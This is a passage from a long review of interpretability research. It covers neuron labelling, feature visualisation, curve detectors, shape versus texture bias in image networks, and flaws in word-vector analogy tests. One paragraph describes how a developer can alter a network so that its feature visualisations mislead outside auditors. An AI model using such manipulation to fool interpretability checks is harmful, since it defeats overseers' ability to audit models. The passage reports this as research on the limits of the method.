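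More detailed work followed within weeks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), argue that MLP neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Part of their evidence is that automated descriptions of a neuron can predict when it fires, which is a stricter test than whether a label plausibly fits its top examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

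In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, so reading one feature picks up traces of others, and she argues that a network that stored features this way everywhere would be too noisy to work. The residual stream also has a greater need for compression. If she is right, the theory that features are overlapping directions and the theory that neurons have nameable functions could both hold in different parts of the same model. This might also help explain why Bolukbasi's group, who studied the residual stream, got such discouraging results.

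### Weak activations and the meaning of "one thing"

The top twenty images out of a million are 0.002% of the inputs. Even Network Dissection used only the top 0.5% of activations. Whether the rest matters depends on how often the neuron fires weakly. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one input in 10,000 and 1 for one input in ten. Averaged over all inputs, the strong activations contribute 0.001 and the weak ones 0.1, a hundred times as much. A label based on the top examples would then describe about 1% of the neuron's total output. That 1% might still be the part that affects the network's output, if later layers ignore small values. Recording activations can't show whether this is so, so several groups in 2026, including Tigges and colleagues, switched neurons off to see what changed.

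When recording from neurons, the observer also has to decide what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland raised this problem with their tulip example, and it comes up with nearly every neuron in artificial networks. They suggest distinguishing sparsity, the fraction of neurons in a population that a given thing activates, from what they call perplexity, how unrelated the things are that a single neuron responds to. A researcher can measure sparsity by counting, at least for the neurons and inputs in the sample. To measure perplexity, a researcher has to judge which things are related, and Olah's team and Cammarata's gave opposite answers for the same neuron.

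A neuron's effect on the output may be a better guide to what it represents than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't connect them. But the software is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John".

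## Generated and altered images as tests of the edge-to-object account

A photograph of a dog contains fur, a snout, perhaps a collar and often some grass, so a neuron that fires for dog photographs could be responding to any of these. To find out which, researchers can generate an image from scratch to excite one neuron, or alter photographs so that two explanations predict different answers. Much of this work bears on the feature hierarchy, which claims that early layers detect edges, that features grow more complex with depth, and that objects are assembled from parts. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others. For example, a network might start with edges and still recognise cats by their fur rather than by assembling their parts.

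### Pictures of each layer

The pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) made the hierarchy vivid. To produce them, Zeiler and Fergus ran photographs through an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet and, for each neuron in a random sample, found the nine photographs that activated it most. For each of these photographs, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and worked backwards through the network to the pixels. The reversal is approximate because some steps keep only the largest value in each small area. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each of these values came from so they could put it back in the same place. The result looks like a piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

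In layer 2, the pictures showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had repeated patterns, such as mesh, and text. Layer 4 had dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had whole keyboards and dogs in various poses. This is close to the standard description of the hierarchy, though much of layer 3 was texture. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one neuron in layer 5 had little in common, but the pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

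Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs to see which regions affected the network's classification. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the classification changed from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball". The network was therefore using the face, but the test doesn't show whether the face's shape or its fur mattered. In a photograph of a car, the most active neuron in layer 5 responded to lettering, while the classification depended most on a wheel.

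Their method needs a real photograph to start from. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that it also failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of networks that lack those keep-the-largest steps.

### Generating an image from noise

Feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, can start without a photograph. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the problem, and writes it as

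*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x*, and *x*\* is the image that makes this activation as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so a program improves one image in small steps:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, whether a slight change would raise or lower the activation, and by how much.
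4. Change all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation is high.

If making one pixel redder raises the activation and making its neighbour redder lowers it, the program makes the first a little redder and the second a little less red. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights rather than the images.

Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without further constraints, usually produces fine noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, links this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. The noise seems to arise partly because some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the calculated changes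 to the image.

Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularisation. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step, though this also removes real edges. They can randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can search only among images that can be produced by a second network trained on what photographs look like. This last method gives the most realistic pictures, but any whiskers in them may have come from the second network.

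A single generated image can also mislead. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes and one curved upwards, but all had a fur-like texture. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to dog fur. The neuron mostly detected texture rather than part of an object. However, the penalty can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

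### Curve detectors

The most careful case for an intermediate step between edges and objects concerns ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, each of which seems to detect curves at a particular angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues chose curves because most researchers accept that networks have edge detectors, but many doubt that they have detectors for ears or cars. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports the tests in detail.

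Images generated for these neurons always contained curves, even when the team penalized the images for resembling each other. Photographs alone would have been less clear, since many of those that most activated one of the neurons, number 379, showed clocks. The team also drew curves of different angles and radii. These drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Sharp corners activated it less, and activation rose as the team rounded them. When the team rotated a photograph that activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle began firing.

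Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle or unrelated images, without seeing how strongly they activated neuron 379. Nearly all the strong activations came from curves, but strong activations are rare, and most images that counted as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors, so it did not publish a hit rate. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also move the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

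The weights provide a different kind of evidence. A curve detector in this layer has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, and these weights are arranged along a curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following its explanation of curve detection. The handmade neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of angles and radii. This is far better evidence than a row of pictures, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

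Even in these early layers, single neurons may not fully account for what the network represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the layers for features spread over several neurons. It found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

### Whether the pictures help people predict

If a generated image explains a neuron, it should help people predict what else will activate that neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw images that activated a neuron very strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with generated images,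 compared with 50% for guessing. With ImageNet photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than novices, and participants did little better on neurons that Olah's team had singled out as easy to interpret.

Generated images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs that most activate a neuron, the simpler method they were meant to improve on. The test favours photographs in one respect, however. If a curve detector's top photographs are mostly clocks, a participant can pick the new photograph with a clock in it without realising that the neuron detects curves. Olah and colleagues had recommended generated images because they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, but participants can do well on this test by knowing either.

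The task was also easy by design, since one of the two new photographs was among the strongest activators in the dataset and the other among the weakest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They had thought larger networks might be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons can represent more things without using one neuron for several of them. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on about 400 million images instead of one million. When photographs were the guide, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest.

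For two of the networks, the team then made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with generated images it was close to chance. People who had learned what a neuron's most activating images look like could barely predict its response to images that activate it slightly less.

### Images that don't reflect normal behaviour

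Generated images can also completely misrepresent what a neuron responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. In one demonstration, InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This works because generated images are so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently. A dishonest developer could therefore mislead an outside auditor who relied on feature visualisation.

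The team also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, since few researchers have to worry about sabotage. They generated images for neurons in the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known category, such as cats. If the generated image captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as cat photographs do. The team measured this on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The generated images scored about 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The newer images that Cammarata's group described in 2026 are meant to avoid this problem.

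Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that better images cannot remove. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for its best image and 0 for its worst. Its output for a photograph of a fox could be 1 or 9, and the two extreme images would be the same either way. Always guessing 5 guarantees an error of at most 5, and no method of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error unless one already knows a lot about the function the neuron computes. For example, the two extremes would be enough if the output were known to depend on a single number and change along a straight line. Knowing only that the function is a neural network does not help.

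The proof is about the worst case, and Borowski's participants did well enough to show that real neurons are easier to predict than that, at least near the extremes of their activation. Feature visualisation remains a reasonable way to form a hypothesis about a neuron, which is roughly how Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it. Confirming the hypothesis takes other evidence, as it did for the curve detectors.

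### A cat with elephant skin

Images that excite single neurons can't establish whether a whole network recognises objects by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

They began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. For manufactured things, it was often many copies of the same object, such as a crowd of bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that a later mistake could not be due to an unrecognisable object or texture. A program then repainted the objects with the textures. The resulting 1,280 images covered every pairing of 16 categories, and the team excluded the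 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 20 images out of 100, the texture category for 60, and some other category for the remaining 20. Its shape bias is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, because the 20 other answers don't count. A network can therefore have a high shape bias and still get many images wrong.

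| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. InceptionV1 is the network in which Olah and colleagues described wheels and windows combining into cars, yet when shape and texture disagreed, its answer matched the texture more than two-thirds of the time.

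People still mostly named the shape when they were told to ignore it and name the texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the team made the images differently, by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, so the exact percentages depend on how the images are made.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that the preference for texture isn't built into this type of network. They repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% when trained on these images, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. Training on the photographs had apparently produced the texture bias because texture was enough to classify them.

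### Small patches and outlines

A network can classify ImageNet images well using only small patches. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a version of ResNet-50 that combines evidence from small patches without using their positions in the image, so it can't use the fact that a car's wheels are below its windows. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard input image, its top five predictions included the correct category 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet.

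High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network assembles objects from parts. Brendel and Bethge went further and suggested that ordinary networks mostly use a more finely tuned version of the same strategy. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

Baker, Lu and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested ordinary networks on shape more directly in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They showed the networks silhouettes filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. Shape had some influence on how the networks classified manufactured objects, but little or none on how they classified animals. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, but they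 recognised some plain silhouettes.

An outline drawing and a silhouette have the same overall shape, so a network that used overall shape should have handled both. Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were using local pieces of contour, such as the curve of an ear, but not how the pieces fit together. To test this, they scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which kept many local edges but destroyed the overall shape. They also made silhouettes with the overall shape intact but the local edges disrupted. In a later summary, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the group concluded that the networks clearly have access to local contours but seem to have none to global shape. The results for the drawings and figurines call for caution because these networks had trained on photographs, and networks often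 do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, whatever cues they use.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the conclusion that networks recognise texture, raising several objections to the cue-conflict test. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the network had more texture than shape to find. People chose their answers by clicking on icons that were small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More generally, a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either of them in normal photographs.

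Burgert's team instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. For two versions, they cut the picture into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffled them. For the third, they smoothed away fine texture while keeping the main edges, and for the fourth, they removed the colour. Twenty people classified the same images, this time by clicking on written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

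| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 79.5% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 27.6% after the finer shuffle. If it had relied mainly on texture, smoothing should have lowered its accuracy the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts.

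However, Burgert and colleagues did not weaken texture and shape equally. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in the images, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. The larger drop in performance after shuffling may partly reflect a larger change to the image. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. The researchers acknowledge that some texture survives smoothing and that the alterations can leave artefacts. The result is good evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't depend entirely on fine texture, but it doesn't show that texture matters less than local shape.

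The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Much of what Burgert's team calls local shape would count as "texture" in the cue-conflict test. Baker's group, using yet another set of images, had already described the networks as relying on local contours. None of these studies suggests that the older networks relied mainly on the overall arrangement of parts.

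Human scores complicate the argument from scrambled images. People overwhelmingly chose shape in the cue-conflict test, yet they kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the team shuffled nine image tiles. Evidently, people can rely on overall shape when it is available and manage well without it. Likewise, a network that still recognises a scrambled car doesn't need the right arrangement, but it might use the arrangement when the car is intact.

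### Newer networks

Training makes a large difference. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept 61.8% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, more than twice as much as the other. CLIP, which was trained with captions, came closest to people on both shuffles and on smoothing. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions makes a network rely more on the meaning of an image and less on low-level cues. They also cite earlier work that found lower texture bias in vision transformers and more human-like use of shape in models trained on both images and language. Newer designs don't always do better, however. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy after the finer shuffle.

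The features an image network relies on also depend on its task. When Burgert's team trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, the network relied more on texture, which makes sense given that the categories include fields and residential areas. Networks for medical images relied more on colour. There may therefore be no general answer to whether image networks use shape or texture.

The benefits of shape bias have also become less certain. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that the ResNet-50 trained on repainted images coped better with most kinds of image distortion, and they credited its use of shape. Later studies cited by Burgert and colleagues found that the repainting may help for other reasons, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. Researchers are still trying to increase shape bias. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape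 Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) does so by changing a pooling step so that it compares values further apart.

### Edges, complexity and assembly from parts

Edge detectors in the first layer are the best-supported part of the account. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures without generating any images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that the first layer of every vision model they had examined consists mostly of edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, so this part of the account holds up once colour is added. In InceptionV1's second layer, some neurons combine opposite edge detectors, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. These neurons resemble the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

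The weak form of the claim that complexity grows with depth has also held up. Olah's team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. Detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves appear in the third layer, circles and triangles in the fourth, and spirals, object boundaries and very rough heads in the fifth. Zeiler and Fergus found that a small shift in an image changed first-layer activations dramatically but had much less effect near the top, as the weak form predicts. The progression is untidy, however, because colour and texture detectors appear alongside the shape detectors, and many neurons in the fifth layer have no simple description. The sorting also relied on human judgement, and the team spent only a few minutes on some neurons. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, fairly simple shapes matter even in much later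 layers.

The evidence on assembly from parts is mixed. Networks represent parts to some extent. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and measured how consistently layer 5 changed, with lower scores for more consistent changes. Covering the left eye scored 0.069, compared with 0.107 for covering random places. In layer 7 the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.068 and 0.073. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced connections from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues to a detector for dog heads. Fur is a texture, so even this clear example of assembly doesn't depend on shape alone.

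A network can detect parts and shapes without basing its answer mainly on them. Burgert and colleagues cite studies that found shape information in networks' deeper layers, but the networks did not consistently use that information to classify images. This would explain why Olah's team found parts combining into objects in InceptionV1 while Geirhos's team found that the same network usually chose texture over shape. The strong version of the hierarchy, in which recognition depends on the right arrangement of parts, fails as a general account of the ImageNet networks of the 2010s. CLIP's scores are much closer to people's, but they measure only its answers, and a network could give human-like answers without assembling objects from parts.

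## Word-vector arithmetic on analogy tests

Analogy tests of word vectors also measure only whether the answers are correct. Each question has the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to ?", such as "man is to woman as king is to ?". If the theory is right, the step from *a* to *b* should also lead from *c* to the missing word. Word vectors did well enough on such questions in 2013 to make the theory famous. Researchers later found that the arithmetic can give the right answer even when the step from *a* to *b* has little in common with the step from *c* to the answer.

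### The procedure and the 2013 results

To answer a question, a program computes

*y* = *b* − *a* + *c*

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to *y*. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

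In the earlier example, with man at (3, 1), woman at (3, 6), king at (7, 2) and queen at (7, 6), *y* is (7, 7). Its similarity to queen is (7 × 7 + 7 × 6) ÷ (9.90 × 9.22), or 0.997. Its similarities to woman, man and king are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.87, so the program returns "queen".

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced the use of word-vector arithmetic to answer analogy questions in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took the vectors from a network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, and wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to ?". Their best vectors answered 39.6% correctly. An older technique based on word counts scored at most 16.5%, and guessing would score a small fraction of one percent.

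*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the simpler and faster networks behind word2vec, Google's program for learning word vectors. It also introduced what researchers now call the Google test set, which has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, covering 14 relations. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. The paper's best vectors, trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6%. Averaging the steps from ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about ten percentage points.

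Some of the sample answers were less impressive. Given copper and its symbol Cu, the vectors correctly matched zinc with Zn and gold with Au, but matched uranium with plutonium, a closely related element, instead of its symbol, U.

### Barring the question's own words

"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space", the 2013 paper on the Google test set, mentions in brackets that the search discards the words in the question, so the program cannot answer with *a*, *b* or *c* even if one of them is closest to *y*. Excluding these words seems harmless, since a person would rule them out too.

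Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule that excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. The closest word to *y* was then *c* in 93% of cases and *b* in another 5%. For "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ___", returning *c* means answering Oslo instead of Norway.

Later studies measured how much of the usual score depends on the rule. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) tested vectors from GloVe, which learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) tested word2vec's Google News vectors. The table gives the percentage of Google test questions answered correctly with each set of vectors.

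| Vectors | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 46 | 30 |
| GloVe, 100 numbers per word | 63 | 33 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 72 | 19 |
| word2vec, 300 numbers per word | 74 | 21 |

Increasing GloVe's vectors from 100 to 300 numbers per word raised the usual score, which excludes the question's own words as answers, by nearly nine points. It lowered the score with those words allowed by fourteen points. Choosing by the usual score would therefore have favored the 300-number vectors, even though they more often returned one of the question's own words.

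The low scores don't refute the theory by themselves. The step might point in the right direction but be too short, in which case excluding *c* would be a sensible correction. But excluding *c* can also make an answer correct when the step does almost nothing. Suppose that man and woman in the worked example had nearly identical vectors, (3, 5.9) and (3, 6), while king and queen stayed where they were. Then *y* is (7, 2.1), and its similarity to king is above 0.999. The program has to discard king, so it picks queen, which comes next at 0.91, and its answer is scored as correct.

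This can happen because the method is equivalent to a comparison of similarities, as Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014. If all the vectors have length 1, the word closest to *y* is the word *x* with the highest value of

cos(*x*, *b*) − cos(*x*, *a*) + cos(*x*, *c*).

A word can therefore win because it resembles *c*, and words in related pairs usually do resemble each other.

Linzen tested how much resemblance alone achieves by ignoring *a* and *b* and returning the nearest neighbour of *c*. This gave the right plural 70% of the time. Even subtracting the step instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time. The full method beat these shortcuts on every relation. For one set of vectors it scored 60% overall, compared with about 24% for the nearest neighbour of *c*, so adding the step did improve accuracy.

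Linzen also asked the questions backwards. A fixed step should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%, and on well-known capitals from 90% to 53%. The first drop is partly unavoidable, because a city is in only one state but a state has many cities. The second drop is harder to explain this way. Across relations, changes in the method's accuracy tended to match changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour shortcut.

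Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that the method depends on how similar the vectors are to begin with, and argued against using it as a benchmark. Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, analysed GloVe's results on two public test sets and concluded that closeness between words carries much more information about the answer than the analogy does.

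### Man is to doctor as woman is to what?

The barred-word rule also shaped a famous claim about bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the Google News vectors completed the title's analogy with "homemaker". The vectors also gave "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Many people took such examples as proof that word vectors absorb the sexism in their training text.

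An unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" would presumably be "doctor", but the program cannot return a word that appears in the question. Nissim and colleagues ran three such questions with and without this rule.

| Question | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
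| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Neither column is a good measure of bias. The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are fair, because without the rule the method usually returns a word from the question, whatever the topic. For example, the same vectors answer that man is to king as woman is to king.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a method that does not need "doctor" as input. It starts from "she" and "he" and searches for other pairs of words that differ in a similar direction. A word paired with itself has no direction and scores zero, so this search could not return "doctor" paired with "doctor" either. The search covered only the 50,000 most frequent words, before further filtering. When Nissim's team used the method to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", it returned "midwife" because the cutoff excluded "gynecologist",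 which is word number 51,839. Other cutoffs, and other limits on how far apart the two words may be, produced "nurse", "doctors" and "woman".

The choice of questions and answers can also let people find what they expect. Nissim's team describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally asked the reverse question and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions, but some of the biased answers in those versions were well down the list of candidates, and one ranked about seven-thousandth on average.

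Other evidence still supports the claim that the vectors contain gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi's team ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", which does not involve the barred-word rule. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. The biases also matched crowd workers' judgments of stereotypes. Nissim's team agree that word vectors encode human biases, and object only to using analogies to measure them.

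### Relations that pass and relations that fail

The Google test set covers a narrow range of relations. Two of its five semantic categories cover countries and capitals, and they contain 57% of the semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) therefore introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each. BATS is more lenient in that it accepts several answers where several are reasonable, such as both "mammal" and "canine" as categories for "dog".

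GloVe's developers had reported about 75% accuracy on the Google test set. Gladkova's team trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on that set but only 28.5% on BATS. A second paper by the same three researchers, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), breaks such results down by type of relation. The table shows GloVe's accuracy on BATS, in percent, for the usual method and two alternatives.

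| Type of relation | Example | Step from one pair | Average step from many pairs | Word class plus similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection (grammatical endings) | student, students | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| Encyclopedic (facts about the world) | Athens, Greece | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| Lexical (synonyms, opposites, parts) | sofa, couch | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Derivation (new words from old ones) | able, unable | 10.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |

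Word vectors of this kind do badly on analogies that test derivation, even though the spelling is regular. They are learned from neighbouring words without using spelling, so the "un" in "unable" doesn't help.

Accuracy varies just as much within a type. Gladkova's team also built vectors by compressing a table of word counts, with several settings. Accuracy with these vectors was between 69% and 79% on capitals, but 0% on animals and their shelters, such as fox and den. It was at most 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation behind the king and queen example.

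The barred-word rule makes a few of the failures unfair. The correct answer to "Bolivia is to Spanish as Peru is to ?" is "Spanish", which the rule excludes because it appears in the question. But this affects only some encyclopedic relations and can't explain the results for synonyms or derivation.

A single pair may also be a poor sample of its relation. Drozd and colleagues point out that Queen is also a band, so the step from king to queen partly reflects that meaning. Averaging over many pairs should cancel out such accidents, and it helped with all four types of relation, as the table shows. But it raised the score for lexical relations by only two points, and it should have raised it more if those relations had a common step hidden under noise.

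The last method in the table does not use a step. A classifier learns to recognise the kind of word the answer should be, such as a capital city, and the program then looks for a word in that class that is close to *c*. With word2vec vectors, this raised accuracy on derivation from 11% to 46%, so the vectors evidently contain a good deal of information about derivation that the usual method misses. But the higher accuracy is not evidence for the theory, because a program can find a negative adjective that resembles "able" even if "able" and "unable" do not differ by the same step as other such pairs.

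### Measuring the steps themselves

A direct test of the theory is to choose the word whose step from *c* is most nearly parallel to the step from *a* to *b*, whether or not the word resembles *c*. When Drozd's team tried this on the Google test set, GloVe's accuracy fell from 80% to 34%. The step to the correct word is therefore usually not the most parallel one in the vocabulary, though it could still be more parallel than chance would predict.

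Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why the usual method so often stays at *c*. They found that the differences *b* − *a* are about as long as the word vectors themselves but lack a common direction. Schluter had instead thought that *b* − *a* is often almost zero because the two words in a pair are so close together, as in the altered example with man and woman.

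A long step in an unrelated direction can score as correct too. Suppose France is (1, 0, 0, 0), Paris is (1, 1, 0, 0), Japan is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Tokyo is (0, 0, 1, 1). The step from France to Paris changes only the second number and the step from Japan to Tokyo changes only the fourth, so the two steps are at right angles. Each step is as long as the vector for Japan. For "France is to Paris as Japan is to ?", *y* is (0, 1, 1, 0). Its similarity is 0.71 to Japan, 0.5 to both Paris and Tokyo, and 0 to France. With the question's words excluded, the program answers "Tokyo" and is marked correct, unless some other word is closer to *y*.

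Fournier's team separated the sources of such a score. If *d* is the correct answer, then

*y* · *d* = *c* · *d* + (*b* − *a*) · (*d* − *c*) + (*b* − *a*) · *c*.

The first term measures how similar *c* and *d* are, and the second measures how well the two steps agree. The third is the same for every candidate answer. In the Tokyo example, the first term is 1 and the others are 0. In word2vec vectors, the first term was also the largest on average, although the second was always positive.

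The same algebra shows how parallel the steps would have to be for the method to work without the rule. For vectors of length 1, *d* beats *c* only if

(*b* − *a*) · (*d* − *c*) > 1 − *c* · *d*.

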